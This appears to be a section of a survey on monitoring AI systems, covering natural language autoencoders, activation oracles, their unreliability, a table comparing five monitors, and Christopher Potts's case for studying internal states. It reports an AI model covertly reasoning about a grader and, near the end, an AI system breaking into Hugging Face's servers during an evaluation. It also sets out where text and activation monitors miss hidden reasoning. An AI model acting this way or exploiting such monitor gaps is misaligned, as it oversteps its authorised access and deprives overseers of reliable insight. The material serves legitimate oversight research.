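A probe can detect only what its designers thought to look for. Two newer methods produce text instead. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, which describes activations without needing questions. One network, the verbaliser, describes an activation in English. A second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both networks when the recovered activation is close to the original.

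*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes how Anthropic researchers used the method to audit the company's models. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the method's descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about a grader in cases where neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading, so a text monitor would have found no sign of it.

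Bazzani and Mossing also tested the method on Qwen3-8B. They asked the model to identify an essay writer's native language, a book's period and a blogger's age group. The model was almost always more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text, so the descriptions revealed information that it did not otherwise report.

The method was less useful for explaining mistakes. In one test, the researchers marked the right answer to 30 questions with a black square, then put the square on a wrong answer to the next. A judge had to tell from the description whether the square had caused the model's error. Performance stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of their changes to the method raised it much. They cite a study in which several activation-based methods, including these autoencoders, were no better than the transcript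 alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Auditors need such predictions to work out what an action depended on.

The descriptions also contain false claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the reconstructor to compare descriptions with the original activation. The true description matched the activation more closely than descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It matched more closely than a fluent description with one false claim only 60.2% of the time, which is compatible with guessing given the 35 cases and standard error of 6.7 points.

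This weakness matters for state tracking, because "beta.log is locked" and "beta.log is unlocked" differ in one claim. A description could be right that the agent is thinking about file locks but wrong about whether the file is locked. Denamganaï points out that the verbaliser is never trained to rule anything out, and suggests adding an objective that rewards it for distinguishing true descriptions from similar false ones. The experiment tested one released autoencoder, and only on facts that the conversation determines, so it does not show how well the method describes a model's plans.

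Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims in the descriptions by rewarding accurate ones late in training. Rewarding accuracy throughout training made the descriptions vague. Describing every token of a long record takes too much computation, so they tried describing averages over many tokens. This helped reveal when a model had invented a fact, as long as the average did not extend beyond the invented passage. But averaging made a secret word harder to find, because the signal was concentrated at the start of the reply.

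Activation oracles have similar problems. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report that oracles invent details and give vague answers. An oracle may also recover the original text from the activations and answer from that, which they call text inversion. A correct answer would then give no evidence of what the model had computed. Their changes made oracles more pleasant to use but only slightly more capable. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles failing to detect particular concepts, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

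Oracles also give no measure of confidence. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to estimate confidence on models with hidden secret words. When an auditor could list the possible answers, scoring each one directly worked best. A lock has only two possible answers, so direct scoring would be the natural choice there. For open questions, the best estimate came from asking 20 times and measuring how often the answers agreed.

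### Five ways to watch one command

Suppose an agent is about to move beta.log, which a background job has just locked. Each monitor can warn its overseer in time only under certain conditions:

| Monitor | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Reads actions | A way to hold the command back and check the lock |
| Reads reasoning | The agent has to write down its plan or its mistaken belief before it acts |
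| Probes for the state | The lock's condition has to be in the activations before anyone asks |
| Probes for the decision | The decision has to form before the command, and the probe must not be reading the next word |
| Describes activations | The description has to get "locked" or "unlocked" right |

The action monitor is the obvious choice for this task because ordinary software can check a lock. The other monitors matter when no simple check exists, such as for finding out why an agent moved a file. A text monitor works only if the agent writes down the step that decides its action, which is likely when it has to replay many toggles and much less likely when it copies a value from the record. When the step isn't written, a state probe would do better only if the agent's command used the state that the probe reads. Because the monitors work under different conditions, a second one can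 catch some of what the first misses, but two monitors that both depend on a written plan would both fail without one.

### Potts and the case for monitoring internal states

In July 2026 Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor who works on interpretability, argued that safety research should rely less on written reasoning. He had just attended a workshop where some participants wanted models to write out all their computation, and a few wanted to ban recurrent architectures. The necessity argument of Korbak and colleagues partly supports these participants' view.

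Potts accepted that monitoring the text is useful today, but gave several reasons not to rely on it. Developers adopted written reasoning because it made models more capable, and he expects them to choose capability over transparency if the two conflict. A model also can't write everything down, because reading the prompt and producing each token already involve rich internal computation. He was also surprised that participants were reassured that current models are bad at deception, even though they expected rapid progress in everything else.

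He therefore favoured better tools for examining internal states, while admitting that an interpretability researcher might be expected to say so and that the existing tools may not be good enough. The results on autoencoders support both that doubt and his call for more research. But an overseer who gave up readable reasoning now would be replacing a monitor that usually works with one that can barely detect a single false claim. OpenAI treats the two approaches as complementary, and an overseer can use both as long as the text remains readable.

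The strongest disagreement is over what to do about architecture. If readable text is the only dependable basis for monitoring, a ban on deep hidden reasoning makes sense even if models lose some capability. Potts believes hidden computation is unavoidable, in which case a ban would only delay the need to understand it.

The day after the workshop, OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal evaluation. OpenAI had not released the system's reasoning when Potts wrote. He bet that the reasoning contained a detailed record of the attack, and said that if it did not, researchers should radically rethink the monitoring of written reasoning.
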